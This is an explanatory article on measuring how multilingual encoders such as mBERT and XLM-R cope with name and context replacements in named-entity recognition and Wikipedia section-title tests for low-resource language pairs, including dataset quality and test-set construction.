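# Testing how multilingual language models handle small input changes in low-resource languages

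## What the test measures: models, tasks and training settings

Named-entity recognition (NER) means finding the names in a text and sorting them by type, such as person, place or organisation. In the sentence "It was the second costly blunder by Syria in four minutes", a model should label only *Syria*, as a location. Srinivasan and Vajjala (2023), in *A Multilingual Evaluation of NER Robustness to Adversarial Inputs*, gave this sentence to a publicly available English model, which labelled it correctly. They then replaced *Syria* with *Hyderabad*, and the model labelled *Hyderabad* an organisation. When they also changed *minutes* to *hours*, the model labelled it a location.

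The model gave Syria and Hyderabad different labels, although the same label should apply to both. That label is arguably "organisation", because the sentence reads like a match report and a football side is an organisation even when it is named after a place.

A perturbation is a small, deliberate change to a test input that should leave the correct answer unchanged or at least known. According to Srinivasan and Vajjala (2023), earlier perturbation tests for named entity recognition (NER) had all used English. Low-resource languages have little text or little labelled data available for training, and a language can have a fair amount of raw text but almost no labels. Much of the evidence for these languages comes from *Cross-Lingual Transfer Robustness to Lower-Resource Languages on Adversarial Datasets* (Manafi and Krishnaswamy, 2024), which altered test sets for 13 language pairs and measured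 the effect on two models, mBERT and XLM-R.

### Multilingual encoders

Both models are multilingual encoders. They use the transformer, the neural-network design behind most current language models, and were pretrained on text in about 100 languages. An encoder outputs a vector (a list of numbers) for each input token rather than writing text, and a further layer can use these vectors for labelling or classification.

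Pretraining needs no labels. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT, the English model from which the other two descend, to recover a random 15% of the tokens in each passage from the words on both sides. They replaced 80% of these tokens with a blank marker and 10% with random tokens, and left the other 10% unchanged. They did not blank every chosen token because the blank never occurs in later use and they did not want the network to depend on it.

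mBERT applies this recipe to Wikipedia in 104 languages. It has one shared vocabulary and no marker for the language of the input, and, as Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, point out, nothing in its training explicitly pushes translations towards similar vectors. For XLM-R, Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, moved from Wikipedia to more than two terabytes of web text in 100 languages. They also drew on small languages more often than their share of the text would warrant, by raising each share to the power 0.3. Under that rule a language with a thousandth of another's text supplies about an eighth as many training examples.

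All these languages share one fixed set of parameters. Conneau and colleagues found that adding languages at first improves performance on low-resource languages, but beyond some point lowers it on every language. Going from 7 to 100 languages reduced average accuracy from 71.8% to 67.7% on a test of logical inference between sentences. They named this the curse of multilinguality, and *Echoes Across Vietnam's Highlands, Delta, and Coast* (2026) still gives it as the reason mBERT and XLM-R often do poorly on low-resource languages.

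Both mBERT and XLM-R are older models. In *mmBERT*, Marone, Weller and colleagues (2025) present an encoder for 1,833 languages and say mBERT is now generally out of use. But the smaller version of XLM-R beat their model by 61.4 to 58.2 on WikiANN, the entity dataset that Manafi and Krishnaswamy use, though they describe this result as a tie. In *Generative vs. Encoder Models for Multilingual NER* (2026), fine-tuned encoders, including mBERT and XLM-R, outscored every text-generating model in ten of eleven Indian languages. The strongest text-generating model was Gemma-2-2B, which is small by current standards, so the comparison tells us little about the largest systems. It does show that mBERT and XLM-R are still worth considering for NER in such languages.

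### Subword tokens and fine-tuning

An encoder has a finite vocabulary, with 30,000 entries in the original BERT and 250,000 in XLM-R. When a word is missing, the tokeniser splits it into pieces that are in the vocabulary. In *Smart Transfers*, the dissertation that grew out of the perturbation study, Manafi (2024) gives the example of *cubes*, which BERT's tokeniser splits into *cube* and *s*. mBERT splits words with WordPiece. Manafi writes that XLM-R uses byte-pair encoding, but Conneau and colleagues describe a unigram language model applied through the SentencePiece tool.

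The choice of tokenisation method probably matters less than the fact that words in small languages tend to break into many short pieces. *NE-BERT* (Nyalang, 2026) introduces a tokeniser for nine languages of Northeast India, plus Hindi and English, that needs about two-thirds as many pieces per word as mBERT's. Because names are also split, a replacement name in a perturbation test can be absent from the training data and still share pieces with names that are there, so some replacement names are newer to the model than others.

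Fine-tuning adapts the pretrained encoder to a task. Researchers add a small output layer, then train both the encoder and the new layer on labelled examples. For NER, the added layer uses each token's vector to score every possible label. Since a word may be split into several tokens, Devlin and colleagues label the whole word based on its first token.

For tasks that need one answer about a whole text, the added layer uses only the vector for a special marker that opens every input. If that vector is *C* and there are *K* classes, the layer is a matrix *W* with *K* rows, and the class probabilities are softmax(*CW*ᵀ), where softmax turns the *K* scores into positive numbers that sum to one. To choose among four candidate continuations of a passage, Devlin and colleagues joined the passage to each candidate, ran the four combinations separately, and trained one extra vector whose product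 with *C* gives each combination its score. The model's answer is the candidate with the highest score.

### Labels and scores

NER datasets mark each word with one of three kinds of label. B- opens an entity, I- continues it, and O means the word lies outside any entity. The type follows the prefix, as in B-PER for the first word of a person's name. (In the original files of the 2003 CoNLL competition, B- appears only where two entities of the same type touch. The version in which every entity opens with B- is the one that Manafi describes.) Take an invented sentence and an invented model's output:

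| Word | Correct label | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|
| Lena | B-PER | B-PER |
| Okoye | I-PER | I-PER |
| flew | O | O |
| from | O | O |
| Cape | B-LOC | O |
| Town | I-LOC | B-LOC |
| to | O | O |
| Oslo | B-LOC | B-LOC |
| with | O | O |
| Unicef | B-ORG | O |
| staff | O | O |

Eight of the eleven labels are right, which sounds respectable, but most of the credit comes from words like *flew* and *from*. The usual scoring rule, which Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, in *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, set out, counts whole entities and demands an exact match. The sentence contains four entities. The model predicted three and got two of them right, since *Town* alone is no match for *Cape Town*. Precision is the share of predicted entities that are correct, 2/3. Recall is the share of true entities that the model found, 2/4. F1 is their harmonic mean:

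F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.667 × 0.5 / 1.167 = 0.571

or 57.1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

That figure pools all the types, which makes it a micro-average. A macro-average is the mean of the F1 scores for each type, here 100 for persons, 50 for locations and 0 for organisations, which gives 50. The difference matters when comparing papers, because Srinivasan and Vajjala report micro-F1 while Manafi and Krishnaswamy discuss macro-F1. Manafi and Krishnaswamy also average the location score over B-LOC and I-LOC, which suggests that they scored individual words and gave partial credit for a case like *Cape Town*. Their F1 values are best compared with one another, and only loosely with exact-match scores from other papers.

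In sentence-level prediction, the model gives one answer per text, which can be a whole passage. Manafi and Krishnaswamy built a task of this kind called section-title prediction, in which the model chooses the right title for a passage of a Wikipedia article from four candidates. The three wrong candidates are titles of other sections in the same article. The score is accuracy, the percentage of passages for which the model chooses the right title, and random guessing would score about 25%.

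### Native training and cross-lingual transfer

Researchers can prepare an encoder for a low-resource language, the target language, in two ways. Native training means fine-tuning on labelled data in the target language and testing in that same language. Cross-lingual transfer means fine-tuning only on labelled data in a better-resourced source language and then testing in the target language. Transfer usually scores lower than native training. Pires and colleagues found that mBERT reached an F1 of 89.86 on Dutch when fine-tuned on Dutch, but 77.36 when fine-tuned on English.

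Researchers often call transfer "zero-shot" when the training data includes no labelled examples in the target language. The encoder may still have been pretrained on plenty of raw text in that language, or on none. For instance, mBERT's pretraining data included Sicilian, but XLM-R's did not. Transfer is no longer fully zero-shot if researchers use a labelled validation set in the target language to choose which version of the model to keep. Conneau and colleagues concede this about their own procedure, but argue that a little labelled data is often available in practice.

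The training setting also affects what a model could have memorised. A natively trained Breton model may recognise a name because it occurs in the training data. A model fine-tuned on French can also recognise names from its training data in a Breton sentence, but only if the two languages write them alike, as with *Tour Eiffel*.

### Three kinds of change

One of Srinivasan and Vajjala's English test sentences ends with "spokesman Bala Naidoo told Reuters". Replacing *Bala Naidoo* with *Jeremy Shukla* changes a name but not its context. The word *spokesman* still signals that a person's name follows, so a model that uses context well should label the new name correctly. Changing *told* to *tells* alters the context but keeps the names, so a model that has simply memorised *Reuters* will still label it correctly. A misspelling such as *spokesmna* usually splits into unfamiliar pieces, so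 a wrong label may have more to do with the tokeniser than with names or context.

Manafi and Krishnaswamy change names and surrounding words, but not spelling. They call these changes task-relevant perturbations, meaning changes aimed at the words the task depends on. Changing the surrounding words needs more care than changing names, because swapping an ordinary word can unintentionally alter the correct answer. For example, *Washington* is a place in "flew to Washington" but more like an organisation in "negotiated with Washington".

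### Reading a change in score

The simplest measure of damage is the drop, the score on the original test set minus the score on the altered one, in points. A negative drop means that the score went up, which does happen. The share retained is the altered score divided by the original. Neither is much use without the scores themselves, as some invented models show:

| Model | Original F1 | Altered F1 | Drop | Share retained |
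|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 78 | 12 | 86.7% |
| B | 60 | 57 | 3 | 95.0% |

Model B is more robust by both measures, since its score drops less and it keeps a larger share of that score. But it scores 21 points lower than Model A on the altered test, so A is the better choice for labelling that text. Transfer models generally start from lower scores than native ones, so they too can be more robust by these measures and still do worse on altered text.

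The two measures can also rank models differently. A third model that fell from 50 to 42 would drop 8 points, less than A, yet retain a smaller share of its score (84%). On a four-way choice, the share retained overstates how well a failing model does. A model that falls from 40% accuracy to 25% retains 62.5% of its score, although it is now doing no better than guessing.

### The practical question

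Someone who wants to find the names in news reports in Breton, a low-resource language, often has only a benchmark score to judge a model by. A good score may not be a reliable guide when the names and wording differ from those in the training data. Manafi raises the same doubt about English, where the best NER models often score above 90 on the standard datasets, but it is uncertain how reliable they are on text with other names.

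*Padārtha* (2026), a benchmark for Classical Sanskrit, splits the entities in its test data into those that also occur in the training data and those that do not. Every model found far more of the first group, and the gap was among the widest for fine-tuned models. When a familiar name had an unusual meaning in context, the fine-tuned models gave it its most common label at least as often as the correct one.

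A split like that cannot fully explain the gap, though, because names missing from the training data may also be rarer or longer, or appear in harder sentences, and any of these could lower the score. Changing only the name in a sentence at least rules out sentence difficulty as a cause.

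## Choosing languages and data

A perturbation test needs pairs of languages with labelled text in both. Manafi and Krishnaswamy chose 13 low-resource target languages and matched each with a better-resourced source language likely to share words with it. Some source languages appear in more than one pair, so there are 21 languages in total.

### The 13 pairs

The language pairs were sorted by three relationships. In a genetic relationship, both languages belong to the same branch of a family, like Czech and Slovak. In an areal relationship, the languages are spoken close together, like French and Breton. In a borrowing relationship, one language has taken many words from the other, as Farsi has from Arabic. Most pairs have two of the three relationships.

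| Source–target pair | Relationship | Entity overlap (%) | Word overlap, section-title data (%) | Section-title examples in target language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish–Asturian | areal, genetic | 47.66 | 29.59 | 85,500 |
| Spanish–Aragonese | areal, genetic | 46.26 | 24.80 | 5,100 |
| Italian–Sicilian | areal, genetic | 43.17 | 25.99 | 1,400 |
| Indonesian–Malay | areal, genetic | 41.87 | 36.34 | 60,300 |
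| Czech–Slovak | areal, genetic | 39.55 | 24.26 | 61,100 |
| Spanish–Catalan | areal, genetic | 36.77 | 17.12 | 100,000 |
| Dutch–Afrikaans | genetic | 31.57 | 22.63 | 29,700 |
| English–Scots | areal, genetic | 25.19 | 29.22 | 5,100 |
| French–Occitan | areal, genetic | 23.61 | 23.09 | 13,700 |
| French–Breton | areal, borrowing | 23.33 | 9.50 | 8,100 |
| English–Welsh | areal, borrowing | 22.07 | 17.31 | 15,200 |
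| Arabic–Farsi | borrowing | 19.94 | 14.65 | 100,000 |
| Arabic–Hindi | borrowing | 4.88 | 2.12 | 42,600 |

(The word-overlap column is for mBERT. The XLM-R figures differ by less than half a point.)

Arabic–Hindi is the control. Hindi has many words of Arabic origin, but the two languages use different scripts and Manafi and Krishnaswamy did not transliterate, so a borrowed word looks completely different in the two datasets. The remaining 4.88% overlap is probably digits and names in Latin letters. The control is not very clean, because Hindi differs from the other target languages in more than its script. Testing the same Hindi sentences in both Devanagari and Arabic script would better isolate the effect of script.

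How closely two languages are related is a poor guide to how many named entities they share. Occitan and French both descend from Latin, while Breton is a Celtic language, yet Occitan and Breton have almost the same entity overlap with French (23.61% and 23.33%). Overlap in ordinary words does reflect ancestry, with Occitan sharing 23% with French and Breton under 10%. A researcher who wants language pairs with high and low entity overlap should therefore measure it before choosing.

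The 13 pairs are also not all independent, because Spanish is the source for three of them, and Arabic, English and French for two each. Eighteen of the 21 languages are Indo-European, a bias that Manafi and Krishnaswamy acknowledge. In *SIB-200*, Adelani, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested topic classification in 205 languages and dialects. Encoders often scored lowest on languages from Africa, the Americas, Oceania and South-East Asia, and on families such as Nilotic and Atlantic-Congo. None of the 13 pairs includes a language from either of these two families.

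### Measuring overlap

Vocabulary overlap is a simple ratio:

overlap = items in the target test data that also occur in the source training data / all items in the target test data

An entity counts as shared only if it has the same spelling and label in both the training and test data. In an invented example, the French training data contain *Tour Eiffel*, *Paris*, *Rennes* and *Brest*, all labelled as places, and *Gustave Eiffel*, labelled as a person. The Breton test data contain *Tour Eiffel*, *Pariz* and *Roazhon* (Rennes) as places, *Gustave Eiffel* as a person, and *Brest* as an organisation, because the sentence is about the football club. Only *Tour Eiffel* and *Gustave Eiffel* match in spelling and label, so the overlap is 2/5, or 40%.

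That figure depends on what is counted. The Breton entities contain seven words, of which four match, so the overlap by word is 57%. If *Tour Eiffel* occurred three more times in the test data, the overlap would stay at 40% for distinct entities but rise to 5/8, or 62.5%, for occurrences. Manafi and Krishnaswamy describe extracting whole entities and then computing a percentage of identical words, so it is not entirely clear which count they used. Manafi's steps for shared-entity replacement match whole entities, so the published overlap may not equal the share of test entities that the replacement changes.

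Overlap also grows with the amount of source training data, since extra French sentences can only add matches. Language pairs are therefore comparable only if each source language has about the same amount of training data. The published figures describe cross-lingual transfer. For native training, the same formula would use the target language's own training data.

### How WikiANN got its labels

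WikiANN is one of the few datasets with entity labels in all 21 languages. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-lingual Name Tagging and Linking for 282 Languages*, produced it without hand-labelled sentences in most of those languages. They started with English Wikipedia and used 2,756 hand-labelled entity mentions to train a classifier. It guesses what kind of thing a page describes from the page's entry in DBpedia, a database of facts drawn from Wikipedia. For example, a page with a birth date is probably about a person. The method reached an F1 of 96.0 when they trained and tested it on 4,853 hand-sorted pages.

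Pan and colleagues then carried the labels into other languages through the links between Wikipedia's language editions. If the English page on Michigan is labelled as a place, the Ukrainian page it links to gets the same label, as does every link to that page in a Ukrainian article. Wikipedia articles usually link only the first mention of a name, so many mentions were still unlabelled. To fill the gaps, they trained a tagger on the sentences they trusted most, ran it on the rest, added its most confident labels to the training data and repeated the process.

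Researchers call such labels silver-standard, in contrast to gold-standard labels made by people. Pan and colleagues warn that scores on silver-standard labels are not directly comparable with scores on human-labelled data.

Many researchers use a smaller version of WikiAnn with fixed splits, which Rahimi, Li and Cohn made for *Massively Multilingual Transfer for NER* (2019). *Toward More Meaningful Resources for Lower-resourced Languages* (Lignos, Holley and colleagues, 2022) reports that Rahimi and colleagues grouped sentences by the type of the last entity and drew equally from each group. Lignos and colleagues checked seven African languages and found that most of the original files had far more places than persons or organisations. The smaller version evens this out, so how much of a test set can be changed by replacing place names depends partly on the sampling.

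Two details would matter to anyone repeating the 2024 study. Manafi and Krishnaswamy list a miscellaneous entity type, but the balanced version of WikiANN has only persons, places and organisations. They also report splitting all their datasets 80:20 into training and test data. The usual Hindi split has 5,000 training, 1,000 validation and 1,000 test sentences, as listed in *CoLaDa* (2023), a paper on cleaning noisy entity labels. Their test sentences may therefore differ from those used for other published WikiANN scores.

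### What WikiANN's defects do to a robustness score

Many WikiANN "sentences" are fragments. Lignos and colleagues found that 2,285 of the 3,438 in Yoruba consist of a single name, as do 1,163 of 1,517 in Kinyarwanda and 3,113 of 7,589 in Swahili. Changing the context cannot affect these items, because they have none. If such a change lowers a model's score by 12 points on full sentences, but two-thirds of the test items are bare names, the reported drop will be only about 4 points. Replacing a bare name removes the only evidence the model had. Fragments therefore make models look more dependent on names, and less dependent on context, than they would be on ordinary text.

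Some labels are wrong. Lignos and colleagues found hundreds of errors in the English data, such as *I was glad* labelled as a place and *List of books written by teenagers* as an organisation, though these make up less than 1% of that data. The Tagalog labels are much worse. Miranda (2023), in *Developing a Named Entity Recognition Dataset for Tagalog*, relabelled the WikiANN test set by hand and scored the old labels against the new ones. The F1 was 67.95 for persons, 35.17 for places and 0.59 for organisations. Miranda's guidelines may explain some of the disagreement, but they probably don't explain an F1 as low as 0.59.

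Wrong labels can make a score rise after a perturbation. If *I was glad* is labelled as a place, place-name replacement puts a real place name there, and a model that correctly left the original phrase untagged now gets the item right. Wrong labels can also inflate the scores of natively trained models, which learn the patterns of the automatic labelling and score higher for reproducing them, while a model trained on another language's data may have learned different patterns. Results on hand-labelled text suggest that these patterns are of little use elsewhere. Miranda found that XLM-R trained on Tagalog WikiANN scored 31.28 on hand-labelled news. Lignos and colleagues added WikiANN to the training data of MasakhaNER, a hand-labelled news dataset for ten African languages, and F1 fell by an average of 0.49 points over the seven languages that both datasets cover. Combining the hand-labelled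 data of all ten languages instead improved results for nine of them.

Repeated names can also make a test provide less evidence than its size suggests. If one name appears in 30 test items, a single unlucky replacement can affect all 30. For languages with large Wikipedias, Pan and colleagues describe preferring sentences whose names appear often in Wikipedia. Such names are likely to recur in other language editions, which would raise overlap for reasons unrelated to how close two languages are.

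Asturian's entity overlap, 47.66%, is the highest of the 13 languages and worth checking. Lignos and colleagues report that Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia, has over five million Asturian names, more than for all but three other languages, and that 97% are identical to the English ones. They suspect automated copying. Much of the match must be ordinary shared spelling, since the figure for Spanish is similar (93.5%), and WikiANN draws on Wikipedia articles, not on these name lists. Copied names could still account for some of the overlap.

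These audits cover English, Tagalog and several African languages, but none of the 13 target languages. A researcher should have a speaker of the target language read a few hundred test items before trusting a drop in scores on WikiANN. The researcher should also report scores for full sentences and fragments separately.

### Building the section-title data

Manafi and Krishnaswamy wanted to use document classification as their second task, but they found no corpus that covered all their languages, and the closest had eight. They made a substitute from Wikipedia, following a method that other researchers had used for Indian languages. They collected pages with at least four sections and used WikiExtractor to pull out each section's text with its second- or third-level title. They turned these into multiple-choice questions with four possible titles, up to 100,000 per language.

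This needs no hand labelling, because Wikipedia's editors have already written the titles, but a passage can contain its own title. In their Welsh example, the text contains the word *logo* and the correct title is "logo", so a model could answer by matching one word. Since each article yields several examples, a random split can also put sections of the same article in both the training and the test data. Manafi and Krishnaswamy do not mention keeping each article's sections together, which would be a simple improvement.

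With an 80:20 split, Sicilian has about 1,120 training examples and 280 test examples. At an accuracy near 60%, random sampling of the test examples alone gives a margin of error of nearly 6 points either way, so small drops in Sicilian accuracy are weak evidence of a real effect. For Catalan, with 20,000 test examples, the margin is about 0.7 points. The reported results are averaged over three runs, which narrows the Sicilian margin only if each run draws a new test set.

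### How low-resource the languages are

Catalan and Farsi reached the 100,000-example limit, as did every source language, and Asturian came close, so none of the three is short of labelled data in this task. The limit also hides differences in size between Wikipedias, such as the Spanish and Catalan ones. Comparing Spanish–Catalan with Italian–Sicilian therefore also means comparing target languages with different amounts of data, since the native models had about 80,000 training examples for Catalan and 1,120 for Sicilian.

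Lignos and colleagues prefer the term "lower-resourced" because scarcity is a matter of degree and depends on the task. Inuktitut, for instance, has plenty of translated government text for machine translation but few labelled datasets for other tasks. For a perturbation test, three amounts are worth reporting for every language: labelled examples for the task, raw text available, and raw text used to pretrain the encoder.

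Models can differ in which languages their pretraining data includes. Manafi and Krishnaswamy partly attribute mBERT's much better results on Sicilian section titles to Sicilian's absence from XLM-R's pretraining data. XLM-R's published language list also lacks Scots, Occitan, Aragonese and Asturian, all of which are on mBERT's. In five of the 13 pairs, then, a difference between the two models could come from their pretraining data and have little to do with how they work.

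mBERT has another advantage on these particular tests. Both test sets come from Wikipedia, as its pretraining text did, so it has probably seen many of the original test passages, though without labels. It has not seen the altered versions. Some of its drop may reflect the loss of familiar text, and only test data from another source could rule that out.

Pretraining on a language does not guarantee good performance in it. Adelani and colleagues compared XLM-R with Glot-500, an encoder pretrained on about 500 languages. XLM-R covers only 90 of their 205 languages and Glot-500 covers 177, but after native training the larger version of XLM-R averaged 75.9% accuracy and Glot-500 only 64.2%. They attribute this to the narrow range of text in Glot-500's pretraining data. They also trained a small network without pretraining, which beat XLM-R by 61.3% to 57.9% on Atlantic-Congo languages. Researchers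 can train a baseline like this with little compute and use it to check whether the encoder has learned anything useful about a language before they measure how robust the encoder is in that language.

### Human-labelled and corrected alternatives

Universal NER is a project in which volunteers label the names of people, places and organisations by hand, following one set of guidelines. *Universal NER* (Mayhew, Blevins and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first release, and *Universal NER v2* (Blevins, Mayhew and colleagues, 2026) expanded it to 30 datasets in 22 languages. The additions include Czech and Indonesian, two of the 2024 study's source languages, but only as test sets of 1,000 sentences. None of the added languages is among the 13 target languages.

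The dataset's most useful feature for perturbation work may be that ten of its languages have translations of the same sentences. A researcher can therefore compare performance drops across languages without wondering whether one language had harder sentences. Some of the human labels are less reliable, however. On the Indonesian sentences that more than one person labelled, agreement was 0.93 for persons but only 0.59 for organisations, often because the same name can mean a place or an institution. A small drop on organisations may therefore reflect unclear labels more than the model's behaviour.

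For African languages, MasakhaNER is the obvious choice, and its successor, MasakhaNER 2.0, extends it to 20 languages. *Human-Annotated NER Dataset for the Kyrgyz Language* (2025) presents the first such dataset for Kyrgyz, made from news articles. *OpenNER 1.0* (2024) gathers 36 hand-labelled collections in more than 50 languages and converts them to one format, which saves researchers much of the work of reconciling label schemes. Sentences with human labels may still be unnatural, and some datasets contain machine translation, including the Hindi part of *MultiCoNER v2* (2023).

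For sentence-level prediction, SIB-200 avoids the size problem of the section-title data because every language, from Sicilian to English, has the same 1,004 sentences (701 for training, 99 for validation and 204 for testing). Four English speakers sorted the sentences by topic, and Adelani and colleagues applied their labels to professional translations. The test sets are small, so each sentence changes accuracy by about half a percentage point. The annotators also agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and Adelani and colleagues dropped the topic "nature" because it was too easily confused with science and geography.

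Correcting an existing dataset often takes less work than starting again. In *WikiNER-fr-gold*, Cao, Béchet and Marteau (2024) revised 26,818 French sentences from WikiNER, another automatically labelled Wikipedia corpus. These sentences could give the Breton and Occitan pairs cleaner training data. In *A Scalable Framework for Automated NER Annotation Correction in Low-Resource Languages*, Ehsan and Solorio (2026) worked on datasets for Urdu, Sindhi and Shahmukhi (Western Punjabi) in which many names had no label. They estimated that about a fifth of the entities in the Urdu training data and 60% of the organisations in the Sindhi data were unlabelled. Such gaps would particularly disrupt shared-context replacement, because an unlabelled name looks like an ordinary word and could be swapped for one.

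Gaps in the training data were filled automatically, but the validation and test sets were revised by hand. XLM-R's F1 then rose by 3.96 points for Urdu, 1.4 for Shahmukhi and 1.44 for Sindhi. The same approach suits perturbation tests, where errors in the test set do the most harm.

New automatic datasets can also avoid some of WikiANN's faults from the start. Plum, Bernardy and Ranasinghe (2026), in *Do LLMs Judge Distantly Supervised Named Entity Labels Well?*, labelled Luxembourgish sentences from Wikipedia links, much as Pan and colleagues had done. They then removed bare names, very short sentences and duplicates, and used large language models to discard sentences with doubtful labels, which left 28,866 sentences. Two native speakers who judged 500 sentences by the same instructions as the models agreed on 414, which suggests that people don't find it easy to judge the labels either.

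*FINERWEB* (Golde, Haller and Akbik, 2025) used two language models to label web text in 91 languages. A third model checked 25 examples per language, judging about 6% of the labels wrong and finding about as many missing. That compares well with the Tagalog part of WikiANN, although no person checked the result. All 91 languages come from XLM-R's pretraining list, so the dataset does not cover Sicilian.

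## Making the altered test sets

Every procedure in the 2024 study takes a labelled test file in the target language and produces a changed copy. Given-name and place-name replacement also need a list of names. Shared-entity, shared-context and combined replacement also need the training file, because they change only what occurs in both the training and test files.

### Names from a list

Manafi and Krishnaswamy scraped the lists from Wiktionary, which categorizes given names and place names by language. Given-name replacement replaces the first word of each person entity with a random name from the list, so *Gustave Eiffel* might become *Yann Eiffel*. This is a mild change because the surname stays, and a model that learned *Eiffel* in training can still use it. The procedure treats the first word as a given name even when it is a title, or a surname in languages that put surnames first.

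Replacing a place name often changes the number of words, so the labels have to change too. *Syntax-driven Data Augmentation for Named Entity Recognition* (2022) gives a rule for replacing a word with a longer phrase. If the old word began an entity, the first new word gets B- and the rest get I-. If it came later in the entity, all the new words get I-. Place-name replacement swaps the whole entity, so it needs only the first part of the rule. For example, *Tour Eiffel* has the labels B-LOC and I-LOC, while a one-word replacement such as *Roazhon* (Rennes) has only B-LOC.

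### Entities and words shared with the training data

Manafi sets out shared-entity replacement in enough detail to program:

1. Read the training file and the test file, and discard every word labelled O.
2. Join the remaining words into whole entities. Start at a word labelled B-, add the I- words that follow, and stop at the next B-.
3. List the entities that occur in both files. These are the shared entities.
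4. List the entities that occur only in the test file, grouped by label. These form the pool of replacements.
5. For each shared entity, draw a random member of the pool with the same label and put it in the sentence.

Once step 1 has removed the O words, only a B- label shows where one entity ends and the next begins. In a file in the original CoNLL format, where B- is rare, step 2 would join unrelated names into one long entity. Step 5 seems to draw one replacement for each distinct entity. Drawing a new one for each occurrence would limit the damage from an unlucky replacement. The pool also contains the test file's labelling errors, so a phrase mislabelled as a place in WikiANN can replace real places in other sentences.

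Shared-context replacement leaves the entities alone and works on single words:

1. Collect the words from both files. Remove entity words, stop words (very common words such as *the* or *of*), single characters and anything containing punctuation. Put the rest in lower case.
2. Words in both lists are the shared words. Words found only in the test file are the candidates.
3. Feed each word to the encoder alone, between its opening and closing markers, and keep the vector of the opening marker.
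4. Compare each shared word with every candidate by cosine similarity, cos(*u*, *v*) = *u*·*v* / (|*u*||*v*|), which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Pick the candidate with the highest value.
5. Replace the shared word with that candidate, and restore the capital letter if the original had one.

If the program that alters the words doesn't restore their capital letters, the test measures two changes at once. In *Resilience of Named Entity Recognition Models Under Adversarial Attack*, Das and Paik (2022) removed capitals from English test data without changing the words, and every model that relied on capitals lost a lot of accuracy.

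Combined replacement applies both procedures. For section-title prediction, Manafi and Krishnaswamy used only shared-context replacement, on the first 128 tokens of each passage. The data for this task has no entity labels, so the procedure presumably treats names like any other word.

The table below shows all five procedures on a Breton sentence describing the Eiffel Tower as a metal tower that Gustave Eiffel built in Paris. *Yann*, *Roazhon* and *Kemper* (Quimper) stand in for random draws from the Wiktionary lists.

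| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Original | An Tour Eiffel zo un tour metalek savet e Pariz gant Gustave Eiffel |
| Given-name replacement | An Tour Eiffel zo un tour metalek savet e Pariz gant **Yann** Eiffel |
| Place-name replacement | An **Roazhon** zo un tour metalek savet e **Kemper** gant Gustave Eiffel |
| Shared-entity replacement | An **Bolz-enor Pariz** zo un tour metalek savet e Pariz gant Gustave Eiffel |
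| Shared-context replacement | An Tour Eiffel zo un **kastell** metalek savet e Pariz gant Gustave Eiffel |
| Combined replacement | An **Bolz-enor Pariz** zo un **kastell** metalek savet e Pariz gant Gustave Eiffel |

*Tour Eiffel* is the same in French, so shared-entity replacement swaps it for a place that occurs only in the Breton file, *Bolz-enor Pariz* (the Arc de Triomphe). *Pariz* stays because the French spelling is *Paris*. *Gustave Eiffel* would also be replaced if the French training data contained that name, but the published example replaces only *Tour Eiffel*.

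In their conference slides, Manafi and Krishnaswamy alter the context by replacing the ordinary word *tour* (tower) with *kastell* (castle). French also has the word *un*, but the stop-word filter protects it. (If a small language has no published stop-word list, someone has to write one.) The other *Tour* is part of a name and has to stay, so the program should check the label at each occurrence rather than drop *tour* from the list because it once appeared in a name. The combined sentence is false, since the Arc de Triomphe is not a metal castle, but its entity labels can still be correct.

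The altered test set depends on the training file, because "shared" means shared with that file. A Breton model trained on French and one trained on Breton get different altered sentences, and probably different amounts of change. Almost no Hindi entity qualifies for replacement when the training data is in Arabic, but many more should when it is in Hindi. Shared-context replacement also depends on the encoder, because mBERT and XLM-R produce different vectors, which often lead to different substitutes. A difference in drop between the two encoders may therefore come partly from different test sentences. To compare two models directly, a researcher should also run both on the same altered file.

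### Other generators and what they need

Shuffling is the easiest alternative because it needs only the labelled file. Srinivasan and Vajjala shuffled entities of the same type within the test set. This changes which sentences the names appear in but adds no new names, so name lengths and overlap with the training data stay the same. Shuffling is therefore a weak test of unfamiliar names, but it is a useful baseline for the other methods because none of the drop in performance it causes can come from new names.

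They took new names from Faker, a Python library that generates made-up personal data for different languages and regions. It supplied only names of people and places, so organisation names stayed the same. Faker offered several regions for English and German, and they used three for each, but it offered only one for Hindi. Smaller languages may have none, in which case a scraped list like the Wiktionary one is the obvious substitute.

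The method for changing the context hides up to three random non-entity words in each sentence and has a pretrained language model fill the gaps. This model must have been trained on the language, so XLM-R would be a poor choice for Sicilian. It may put the original words back, leaving the sentence unchanged. Using the encoder under test to fill the gaps is also unwise, because the new words would be ones to which it already assigns high probability, and this could make the altered sentences easier for it than for other models.

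Srinivasan and Vajjala also paraphrased about 500 sentences from each English dataset with Quillbot, a commercial tool. Paraphrasing changes a sentence's structure as well as its words, but the tool sometimes changed names too, such as *United States* to *U.S.* They discarded sentences where a program could not match the original entities to the paraphrased text, which left 373 to 399 per dataset. They knew of no reliable paraphraser for other languages.

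Lin, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *RockNER*, built a more demanding pipeline for English. An entity linker, which matches names in a text to database entries, connects *Beijing* to its Wikidata entry. The entry gives a narrow class, "big city", and other members of that class, such as *Bari*, become possible replacements. Lin and colleagues curated the classes by hand and removed entities that the linker had matched wrongly. They created replacement names for people by combining first, middle and last names at random. To change the context, they masked nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and filled each gap with a word that BERT ranked between 100th and 200th, because they wanted words that were less predictable but still grammatical.

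Narrow classes are clearly better than a general list of places because a city replaces another city and a river replaces another river. The method also introduced many names that the model had not seen in training. In the original test data, 76% of the entity words for countries, cities and states had occurred in training, compared with 17% in the altered data.

Lin and colleagues also selected for difficulty. They kept replacement names that the tested models got wrong when the name stood alone as a sentence, and altered contexts that lowered the weakest model's score. Suppose a model mislabels 10% of city names on their own. A random draw would mostly produce names the model can handle, while the filter would keep only names from the 10% it mislabels. When both names and contexts changed, the best model's F1 fell from 92.4 to 58.5. That is a fair measure of performance on names and contexts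 chosen to be hard, but it is not directly comparable to a drop from random replacement.

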